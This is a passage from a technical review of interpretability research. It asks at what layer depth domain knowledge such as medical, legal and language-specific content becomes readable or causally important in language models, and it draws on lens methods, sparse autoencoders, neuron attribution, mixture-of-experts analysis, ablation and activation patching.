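In multi-token answers, the later tokens emerged at earlier layers than the first. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is harder to predict because the model has to account for the ones that follow.

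Any claim that medical content appears unusually late has to account for other properties of the words tested. "Ethosuximide" is a rare noun that probably spans several tokens, so its first token might appear only 80% of the way through the layers, even in a model that processed medical text the same way as other text. A fair comparison between medical and everyday text would match the words for frequency, grammatical role and number of tokens.

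On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the model settled on one of them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens by using activation patching. They copied activations from the model's run on a sentiment question, with the options "positive" and "negative", into its run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied at a late one.

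In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth the tuned lens predicted. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the switch too late, because words such as "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top predictions. A lens applied to a medical exam question may therefore show the answer format well before it shows any medical knowledge.

### Harder questions and extra layers

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested whether harder questions need more layers. They generated 100 short family stories for each length from 2 to 10 relationships. In a story with two relationships, for example, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". There were 14 possible answers, each a single token. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters from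 several model families.

Curth and colleagues used the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each layer was to a readable answer, rather than what a trained translation could predict from it. They measured the total probability of the 14 family words separately from the accuracy of the top prediction. Measuring these separately would also be useful in medicine, where a layer might give drug names in general a high probability before it ranks the right drug first.

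In every model, the lens gave family words a very high total probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Accuracy varied more. In the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and performed poorly at every length.

Curth and colleagues used activation patching, which does not depend on the lens. They changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original activation at a single token and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information about the changed relationship generally began to spread to later tokens at earlier layers, so some of the computation started sooner. A lens at the last token wouldn't necessarily show this.

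Fine-tuning can also change the depth at which answers become readable, even when the subject and architecture stay the same. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories for 20 epochs. When they applied LoRA only to the attention blocks, family words became readable at about the same depth as before. Full fine-tuning made them readable much earlier, particularly in the larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. These models also did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relationships, longer than any in training, while the LoRA models still did well.

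### Where answers converge

*The Shape of Wisdom* tracked answers without translating activations into words. It asked four models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as the country a person is a citizen of. For each answer $a$, it took the $n$ questions that the model had answered that way and averaged their last-token activations, $h^{(1)}$ to $h^{(n)}$, at each layer:

$$c_a = \frac{h^{(1)} + h^{(2)} + \dots + h^{(n)}}{n}$$

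This average is the answer's centroid. The measure of readability was how often the activation for a new question, about a different subject, was nearest to the centroid of the answer the model gave. In every model it jumped at a single layer:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Relative depth | Readability just before | Readability at the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% |
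| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% |

A baseline that used only the spelling of the question reached 11–18%, so the wording explains little of the result. The kind of answer mattered more. Readability jumped by 41–52 points for countries, cities and languages, but by only 7–19 points for sports, the one category whose answers are not names. So a sharp jump for drug names would not guarantee one for medical procedures or legal principles.

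To test whether the model uses the centroids, the study took questions the model had answered wrongly and shifted the activation at one layer:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

Shifts made before the jump corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% depth, they corrected between 83% and 97%, depending on the model, compared with 2–4% for random shifts of the same size. Late shifts may work only because they write the answer directly into the output. The failure of early shifts is more informative, because even much larger ones rarely worked in the model where the study tried them. They may fail because the model retrieves the answer before the jump at an earlier token, such as the person's name, and attention brings it to the last token only at the jump. The study did not test this explanation.

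Llama-3.1-8B's jump comes at layer 15, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that one-token facts reach the top rank in Llama3-8B at layer 20. The models and questions differ, but an answer could well be identifiable from its centroid several layers before the tuned lens ranks it first. Domain facts would then be in the middle layers by either measure, with long names becoming readable nearer the end.

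### Are the last layers generic?

Some evidence fits the idea that late layers do general finishing work. Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models, the final layers reduced the total probability of family words and spread the prediction over more tokens. They suggest that this may improve calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. With Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on ten-step stories, applying the logit lens to intermediate layers gave the right answer up to 50% of the time, but the final output was right only 10% of the time and often began with a blank to fill in. This may be partly because the prompts lacked the model's chat format. A medical test that scored only the output could likewise miss an answer that the middle layers had already produced.

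Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens and found a similar change near the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between about 38% and 92% depth, the lens often showed abstract content that persisted across tokens. After that, it mostly showed the next token. In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens showed "fruit" and "orange" in the middle layers and "edly" in the last ones.

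Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. On a passage from a clinical paper, the model still wrote fluently but no longer made a prediction that depended on the paper's topic. This result directly supports the view that intermediate layers carry domain content, but it is only one example.

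Other results show that late layers help determine the content of an answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 ranked first in the Jacobian lens at about 71% depth and 42 about eight percentage points later, but the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. The first tokens of Gupta and colleagues' longer facts appeared at layers 25–27 of 32, close to the start of the last fifth of the model. For Keng and Sun's medical definitions, the components that contributed most directly to the right answer were also in the upper half of the model.

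Calling late layers "generic" can therefore mean that they perform the same operation in every field or that their weights hold no domain content. The first could be true without the second, because late layers may raise the score of a suitable next token in every field but still need weights that distinguish "ethosuximide" from "ethanol". The lens results support the first meaning much better than the second. Removing late layers and comparing the damage across domains would be a more direct test.

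### English in the middle, another language at the end

Output language is another test of what late layers do because language, like domain, affects which words suit the context. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 2 models and found English words in intermediate layers even when the prompt and the answer were in other languages. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) summarises the result by saying that models pass through an English-like space before producing the target language.

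Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that which language appears in a model's intermediate predictions depends heavily on the method used to read them. They applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a statistical model of where each language lies in activation space to the same activations. On open-ended prompts, the logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the other two favoured the languages of the task. In translation tests, English was weaker in the more multilingual Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B than in Llama-2-7B. The estimates changed little between subject areas such as science and the humanities, so the balance of languages, at least, seems similar across domains.

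Causal experiments make the order of events clearer. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the last-token activation from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a different sentence. If both had the same effect, the activation was supplying something general, such as the output language, but if only the matching sentence helped, it was supplying content.

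In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layer 16 switched the output to English whichever sentence the activation came from. The matching sentence gave a clear advantage only from layer 17. A reading-comprehension test with four options showed the same change, as accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with the matching activation but stayed near chance with the control. The order was the same in all three models:

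| Model | Default to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 47% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 59% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 44% | 75% |

The evidence for the last column is weaker. It comes from pairs of closely related languages, and copying an activation in Gemma-3-4B rarely switched the output from one language to the other. At most 12% of outputs switched between Norwegian and Swedish, and at most 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. Switches between languages with different scripts also began late, mostly at layers 22–24, but were more common, reaching 44% for Khmer and Chinese. The logit lens gave a similar order without any intervention.

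Two smaller findings also suggest that models choose content before words. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), copying activations at layer 14 of Llama 3 transferred French sentence structure to a German translation. The paper concludes that the model chooses the words later. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found romanised word fragments in a model's last ten layers, but treats them as a sign of what can be decoded rather than of what the model uses.

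If late layers can select words to fit a language, they might also select words to fit a field, such as "myocardial infarction" rather than "heart attack" in a cardiology report. The language experiments make this plausible but don't test it.

### What a lens can miss

A model may represent content before the logit lens shows it. Suppose layer 1 of the three-layer model had already represented ethosuximide, but in a direction orthogonal to the rows of $W_U$ for "the" and "eth", and layer 3 only converted it into a form the logit lens can read. The table would be exactly the same.

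*The Shape of Wisdom* found something similar in a real model. At 90% depth in Llama-3.1-8B, it removed each activation's component along the output directions of the answer names. Readability stayed at 94%, although this removal would have left little for the logit lens to detect.

The top predicted words also reflect only a small part of what the activations contain. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes recovered the sphere's material and the colours of other objects from the residual stream with near-perfect accuracy, though the question mentioned neither. The final scores for "yes" and "no" contained much less information. Similarly, a layer could represent a patient's age, diagnosis and medication while the lens showed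 only "the".

Long words are also hard to identify because each lens, in its basic form, shows single tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that "photo" could be the start of "photoperiodism" or of many other words. "Eth" is just as ambiguous, so a researcher who sees it at layer 20 can't be sure that the model is predicting the drug's name.

Even when a lens clearly shows some content, that does not show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and found that the name of each passage's language appeared in the Jacobian lens at similar rates whatever the task. For a Spanish passage, they then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

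## At what depth do domain-specific features, neurons and experts appear?

The logit lens describes activations in single tokens, so it can't show "infectious mononucleosis" as one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can, because it learns a set of directions from a large sample of activations and isn't limited to the model's vocabulary. Researchers call these directions features, and many match recognisable concepts. Counting the medical features at every layer would be a fairly direct way to find where a model represents medicine. Similar counts are possible for individual neurons and for experts, the alternative MLP blocks in many large models.

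### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ from one layer of the model and gives each feature $i$ a strength $f_i(x)$, which is zero for most features. Its decoder then adds up the features' directions $d_i$, weighted by those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping the number of active features small. The SAE might rebuild the activation at "seizures" from a feature for epilepsy, another for plural nouns and a few dozen more.

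The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The sums are over tokens $t$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Many papers instead report the variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU.

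Take an invented layer whose activations contain only two numbers. For four tokens, they are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first number is positive in medical text and negative in legal text. The second distinguishes ethosuximide from carbamazepine in the medical tokens, and "plaintiff" from "defendant" in the legal ones. An SAE with two features, pointing along (1, 0) and (−1, 0), rebuilds the tokens as (3, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (−3, 0). The average activation is (0, 0), so every token lies at a squared distance of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ from it, and every reconstruction has a squared error of 1:

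$$\text{FVU} = \frac{1+1+1+1}{10+10+10+10} = 0.10$$

This SAE explains 90% of the variance but does not capture the difference between the two drugs. The FVU counts all variance equally, whether or not the model uses it.

A second measure, loss recovered, accounts for how the model uses the activations. The researcher replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much the model's prediction error rises. If the error is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the reconstructions and 10.0 with zeros in their place, the SAE has recovered $1 - 0.4/8.0 = 95\%$ of the loss.

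### What a gap between medical and general text would show

Suppose a general-purpose SAE at layer 20 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on ordinary web text and 35% on medical text. The gap shows that medical activations contain structure for which this SAE has no features. That structure could have come from an earlier layer, because the residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers, and the gap could be just as large at layer 5. If the SAE saw too little medical text in training, the gap may reflect its training data more than the layer.

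To measure the effect of depth, a researcher would have to train SAEs of the same size on the same text at every layer, ideally for two domains in the same format, and compare the gap across layers.

### Medical SAEs on Gemma 2

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on medical text alone. They argued that an SAE has a limited number of features, and that one trained on general text uses most of them for common patterns. They used about 195,000 medical questions with answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope, a public set of general SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

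On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general ones of similar size and sparsity, and they recovered more of the loss. O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether a linear function of the activation could predict what each SAE had missed. If it can, the SAE probably missed directions it could have learned. A linear function predicted the medical SAEs' errors less well, so these SAEs had apparently captured more of the available structure.

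The medical SAEs also had features for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the examples from Gemma Scope, on the same kind of text, included features for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". But one medical feature responded to "lapse" in "mitral valve prolapse" and "uterine prolapse", so it may represent little more than a word fragment rather than a clinical concept.

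Some of the improvement could come from format. About 94% of the training examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and all of them had the same layout. An SAE trained on legal exam questions would show how much of the gain remains when the subject changes.

The study trained SAEs only at layer 20, so it provides almost no evidence about depth. Layer 20 is about 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B's 42. The medical SAEs did better in both models, so their advantage isn't confined to one relative depth, but the models also differ in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. We still don't know whether medical features are more common at layer 20 than at layer 5.

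### A few large activations can distort the score

SAE scores could also be misleading if the experiment were repeated at every layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined models in which a few activation values are far larger than the rest. In the middle layers of these models, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, so an SAE can get an excellent score by reproducing that direction and little else.

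In the two-number example, changing only the 3s to 30s puts each token at a squared distance of 901 from the average. The squared error is still 1, so the FVU falls from 10% to 0.11%, even though the SAE still can't distinguish the two drugs.

If $w$ is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then the error on everything else is

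$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. This inflation of the explained-variance score is much weaker in Gemma 2, where the dominant direction accounts for 70–78% of the variance in the middle layer and the score understates the error on the rest by a factor of three to five. The inflation is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of medical SAEs over general ones, which O'Neill and colleagues compared at the same layer.

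Comparisons between layers are more likely to mislead, because the dominant direction's share of the variance changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, that share is much smaller at the last layer than in the middle. Reconstruction could get worse towards the output only because the dominant direction has shrunk, and a researcher could easily conclude that late layers hold richer content. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, and adding it back afterwards, avoids the problem.

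A count of medical features at one layer may depend partly on chance, because SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 this way, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Removing the dominant direction made the most important features far more consistent across runs, but between a third and just over half of all features in the dictionary still had no match.

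A model may have knowledge for which an SAE has no feature. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

### Language-specific features in late layers

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs across all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using public SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer. These SAEs reconstruct the output of each MLP block instead of the residual stream. This helps with questions about depth, because a feature at layer 14 then reflects information that layer added rather than information carried over from earlier layers.

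For each feature, they measured the share of tokens on which it was active in each of 15 languages. Dividing these shares by their total gives a distribution $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$, whose entropy measures how specific the feature is:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A feature active only in Thai has an entropy of 0, while one equally active in all 15 languages has an entropy of $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$. A feature counted as language-specific if, in one language, it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples, and if it was active less than half as often in every other language.

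Of about two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. The trend was similar in Gemma 2. This fits the translation experiments described earlier, in which the content became fixed before the target language did.

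Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages, so the model does use these features. However, Andrylie and colleagues changed several layers at once, so the test does not isolate the contribution of the late layers.

In these results, the MLP blocks of late layers write features that are active almost exclusively in one language. This is evidence that the weights of late layers hold something specific to the input, and so are not generic in that sense.

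This is less certain for medicine. Language affects nearly every word of a text, whereas a feature for absence seizures might be active on only a few words in a chapter. The requirement that a feature be active on more than 10% of tokens would have excluded it. A similar study of domains would have to include much rarer features, which are harder to measure reliably.

### Neurons for legal reasoning

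A neuron is a single entry in the expanded vector inside an MLP block. Unlike SAE features, neurons are part of the model itself, so studying them requires no extra training. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for neurons that matter in legal questions. They used seven open models and seven tasks: three sets of legal questions (from China, the United States and Switzerland), medical exam questions, school mathematics, physical common sense and translation. They scored each neuron by

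$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the right answer. The score estimates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.01, for example, would be worth about two percentage points. They averaged the scores over a set of training questions, took the top 0.5% of neurons and set them to zero on new questions. They also included entries in the vectors that attention blocks use to decide which earlier tokens to draw on.

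Suppressing domain-specific neurons in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 0.3% on medical questions and from 67.8% to 0.2% on American legal questions. Suppressing the same number of random neurons had little effect on either.

After the suppression, Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on the common-sense questions, which have two options. A model that had lost its common sense but could still answer would be right about half the time, so Qwen3-8B had probably stopped giving valid answers at all. This suggests that the suppressed neurons included some that it needs for any multiple-choice question. Some of the baselines are also odd. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered only 5.0% of medical questions correctly before any intervention, and 23.0% with random neurons suppressed.

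Part of the explanation is that, in some models, many of the top neurons are shared by every task. In Llama-3.1-8B, 37% of them were the same across all seven tasks, compared with 14% in Gemma-3-12B and none in GPT-OSS-20B. When Onami and colleagues left the shared neurons intact and suppressed only a task's remaining top neurons, performance fell mostly on that task. This is better evidence of specialisation than the original collapse.

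The neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively strongly in five of the models, even though the tasks covered different legal systems and languages. But in four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and common sense. Onami and colleagues suggest that some neurons are important for reasoning in general. Format could also explain the overlap, since the legal, medical and common-sense tasks were all multiple-choice, while mathematics and translation were not. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, because its legal neurons overlapped with those for mathematics and medicine.

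The results on depth varied by model:

| Model | Where the top neurons were |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B | Mildly concentrated in middle MLP blocks |
| Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Attention blocks, from the first layer to about two-thirds of depth |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | Spread across all layers, in both MLP and attention blocks |

Within each model, the neurons for all seven tasks, including law, medicine and translation, were at about the same depths, so depth seems to depend more on the model than on the domain. Onami and colleagues question the view that important neurons are always in middle MLP blocks. They point out that earlier studies used short factual prompts, while legal and medical questions run to several sentences. The difference in prompts may explain the conflict with earlier work, but not the differences between these models, which all answered the same questions.

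### How mixture-of-experts models route tokens

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a few of a layer's experts for each token, so developers can give it far more weights without needing much more computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and every token passes through eight experts per layer.

A small network called the router chooses the experts. It gives each one a score, keeps the $k$ highest and converts those scores into weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum

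$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and uses the top two. Softmax gives the first a weight of $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$ and the second a weight of 0.27, while the other two do nothing.

The router makes a new choice for every token at every layer, so expert 5 at layer 10 has no connection to expert 5 at layer 11. The word "expert" is misleading, because ordinary training doesn't assign subjects to experts. They could instead specialize in punctuation or parts of speech. If one expert held most of a model's medical knowledge, a hospital could give that expert more weight. Some unlearning methods try to gather hazardous knowledge in experts that a developer can then remove.

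### Do domain experts exist?

Do, Le and Tran (2026) conclude in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* that such experts do exist. They scored each expert by how often a domain activates it and how strongly it favours that domain's most informative tokens. When they tripled the router's weight for the top mathematics expert, all ten models they tested improved on mathematics questions.

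When Do and colleagues boosted chemistry experts in GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on chemistry questions rose from 50.2% to 79.2%. But a rival method that boosts experts associated with general reasoning reached 78.0%, so most of the gain may come from more effective reasoning rather than from chemistry knowledge. Their method for scoring experts ignores which layer an expert is in, so it provides no evidence about depth.

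Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Gets Activated* that only a minority of experts in three models had a clear preference for one domain. The domains were emotions in television dialogue, school mathematics and MMLU exam questions. These differ in task and style as much as in subject, and MMLU itself covers medicine, law and mathematics.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which they were most active. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, rather than cover broad fields such as biology. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 16 layers, an expert near the input completed chemical endings such as "-amine", and one about a third of the way through dealt with patents and legal citations.

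Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what each expert contributes instead of how often the router selects it. They trained SAEs on the output of whole MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum, the strength of each active feature splits exactly into contributions from the experts and a constant:

$$f_i = \sum_j g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

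Here $w_i$ is the encoder's direction for feature $i$, $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, and $b_i$ is the constant. At layer 30, the router's top-weighted expert had an average weight of 23%, but the largest contributor to a feature accounted for 51% of the positive contributions.

Zhuo and colleagues then labelled each expert at layer 30 by the features it mainly supplied. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% for the other experts. Another specialised in geometry. Some experts combined seemingly unrelated subjects, such as algorithms and physical fitness. When the 128 labels were grouped, 28 experts fell under computing, 20 under mathematics and reasoning, and 36 under matters such as punctuation, language and names, which don't belong to any subject.

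Experts may still be too large a unit for locating domain knowledge. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied neurons inside the experts of six models. For each sample of chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

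These neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. On average, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons specific to one domain, and the router sent those experts more tokens from that domain. This helps to reconcile the earlier findings, because an expert can be used more for medical text and still process text from other domains.

Format also affected which neurons ranked highest. Multiple-choice and free-text samples with the same kind of content shared 35% of their top neurons on average, whereas two samples in the same format shared 61–67%.

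### Where in the model do experts specialise?

The strongest claim about depth comes from *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, which estimated the contribution of all 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a 32-layer model. It used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. For each expert $i$, the method compares accuracy with and without that expert, averaged over many combinations of the others:

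$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of other experts left intact and $v$ is the model's accuracy. The averaging matters when experts can replace each other. If either of two experts is enough to answer a question, removing one at a time has no effect, so both seem useless. Shapley values give each half the credit.

In the first six layers, the same experts were important for arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. In the remaining 26 layers, related tasks such as addition and subtraction had similar important experts, but these experts differed sharply between arithmetic, language identification and naming capitals. The middle layers contributed a great deal to arithmetic but very little to recalling capitals.

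This supports a division between shared early layers and specialised later ones. It doesn't distinguish the middle layers from the final ones, because the second group runs from 19% of depth to the output. The factual test was also very small, covering the capitals of only 20 countries.

Other studies of experts give different answers:

| Study | Models | What it measured | Result on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
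| *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* | Mixtral 8x7B | Accuracy with and without each expert | Shared experts in the first six layers, task-specific ones after |
| Hu and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, DeepSeek-MoE, Qwen1.5-MoE | Change in the output when the router's scores change | Most influential experts in the middle |
| Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE-1B-7B | Which tokens experts receive and promote | Inputs most specialised early and in the middle, outputs late |
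| Zhou and colleagues | Six models from the Qwen, GLM and OLMoE families | Size of each neuron's contribution | Domain preferences in every layer |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Share of each feature that an expert supplies | Similar concentration at 8%, 63% and 96% depth |

Mixtral 8x7B appears on both sides of the disagreement about the middle layers, so differences between models can't fully explain it. Differences in tasks and measures are more likely causes. Hu and colleagues changed the router's scores slightly and measured how far the output probabilities moved, whether or not the answer became wrong. Their pattern was similar for emotions, mathematics and MMLU, so it shows that middle experts strongly influence the output in general, not that they hold domain knowledge. The Shapley study counted right and wrong answers. Recalling a capital may require little of the multi-step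 computation that made the middle layers important for arithmetic. If many middle layers each supplied part of a fact, each would also get little credit.

The findings about early layers may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different units. Zhou and colleagues found neurons with domain preferences even in the earliest layers, where the Shapley study found shared experts. Two tasks can depend on the same expert while using different neurons inside it. However, Zhou and colleagues selected the same share of neurons from every layer, so their study can't show which layers are most specialised.

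The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B call for similar caution. Zhuo and colleagues found that one or two experts supplied most of a typical feature's activation in all three layers they examined, but identified the subjects of those features only at layer 30. The experts at layer 46 could be just as specialised, but in sentence structures instead of subjects.

The late layers of OLMoE provide better evidence on this point. Herbst and colleagues sorted the model's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens and measured how far each expert's preferences differed from the layer average. The tokens that experts promoted became much more distinctive in the late layers, particularly when the groups were small. Herbst and colleagues take the higher scores for small groups as proof that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains. But splitting groups can hardly make two distributions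 look more alike, so such scores tend to rise with finer groups whatever the experts do.

The rise with depth also appears when the number of groups stays fixed, so it is not an artefact of group size. Some of it may come from the logit lens, which Herbst and colleagues used to identify the promoted tokens, because the lens is unreliable in early layers. Their individual examples are stronger evidence. An expert at layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 92% of the way through the model, promoted the names of places in Iran after text about its provinces, counties and districts. Another, near the end of OLMoE, completed the rules of role-playing games, linking "DR" with "Damage Reduction". Both experts help to choose the next word, as the usual account of late layers predicts, but they need content from a particular subject to do so.

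## Which layers does a domain task depend on?

An expert near the end of a model may promote Iranian place names, but other layers might supply the same names without it. Researchers have to remove layers or replace activations to find out what the model depends on.

### Removing a layer

Layer ablation, in its simplest form, sets the outputs of one layer's attention and MLP blocks to zero:

$$a_\ell = m_\ell = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$$

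The residual stream passes through unchanged. The researcher repeats the test on the damaged model and records the drop in accuracy. Layer pruning permanently removes layers, usually to make a model smaller and faster.

Suppose removing layer 30 lowers a model's score on medical questions from 80% to 50%. If its score on legal questions in the same format falls from 78% to 49%, the layer probably does something both subjects require, such as processing the answer options. If the legal score falls only to 76%, the layer matters much more for medicine. Some of the drop may also occur because later layers receive vectors unlike those they learned to process in training.

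*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) included the kind of control this requires. It disabled components that seemed to specialise in recalling facts, then components that seemed to specialise in reasoning, and finally a random set of the same size:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
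| Random | −2% | −2% |

Each targeted removal hurt one ability and left the other mostly intact, so general damage can't explain the results. The removed components included single attention heads and neurons as well as whole layers. Fifteen layers scattered between 3 and 25 counted as specialised for recall, but only layers 1, 2 and 18 did for reasoning. The reasoning tasks were linguistic puzzles, so the results distinguish two kinds of task rather than two domains.

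### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, used it to find where models process classes of drugs. One of their questions asks which of two compounds, (A) ergotamine or (B) araldite, belongs to the vasoconstrictor agents, which narrow blood vessels. The method takes three runs:

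1. In the clean run, the model processes this question, whose answer is A, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, "bronchoconstrictor" replaces "vasoconstrictor", which changes the answer to B.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the second question again, but the researcher inserts a saved activation from the first at one layer and token.

Write LD for the logit difference, which is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The normalised patching effect is

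$$P = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

If the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the counterfactual run and 1.8 in the patched run, then

$$P = \frac{1.8-(-2.0)}{3.0-(-2.0)} = \frac{3.8}{5.0} = 0.76$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference for A. The formula becomes unstable when the model hardly distinguishes the two questions. With differences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7 in the same order, $P$ is 3, which is due more to the small denominator than to the layer.

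Ablation tests whether a layer is necessary, while patching tests whether an activation is sufficient to change the answer. A patch to the residual stream at layer 20 also carries everything that layers 1–19 wrote there. To attribute the effect to a particular layer, a researcher has to patch only the output of that layer's attention or MLP block.

### Causal tracing and the origin of the claim

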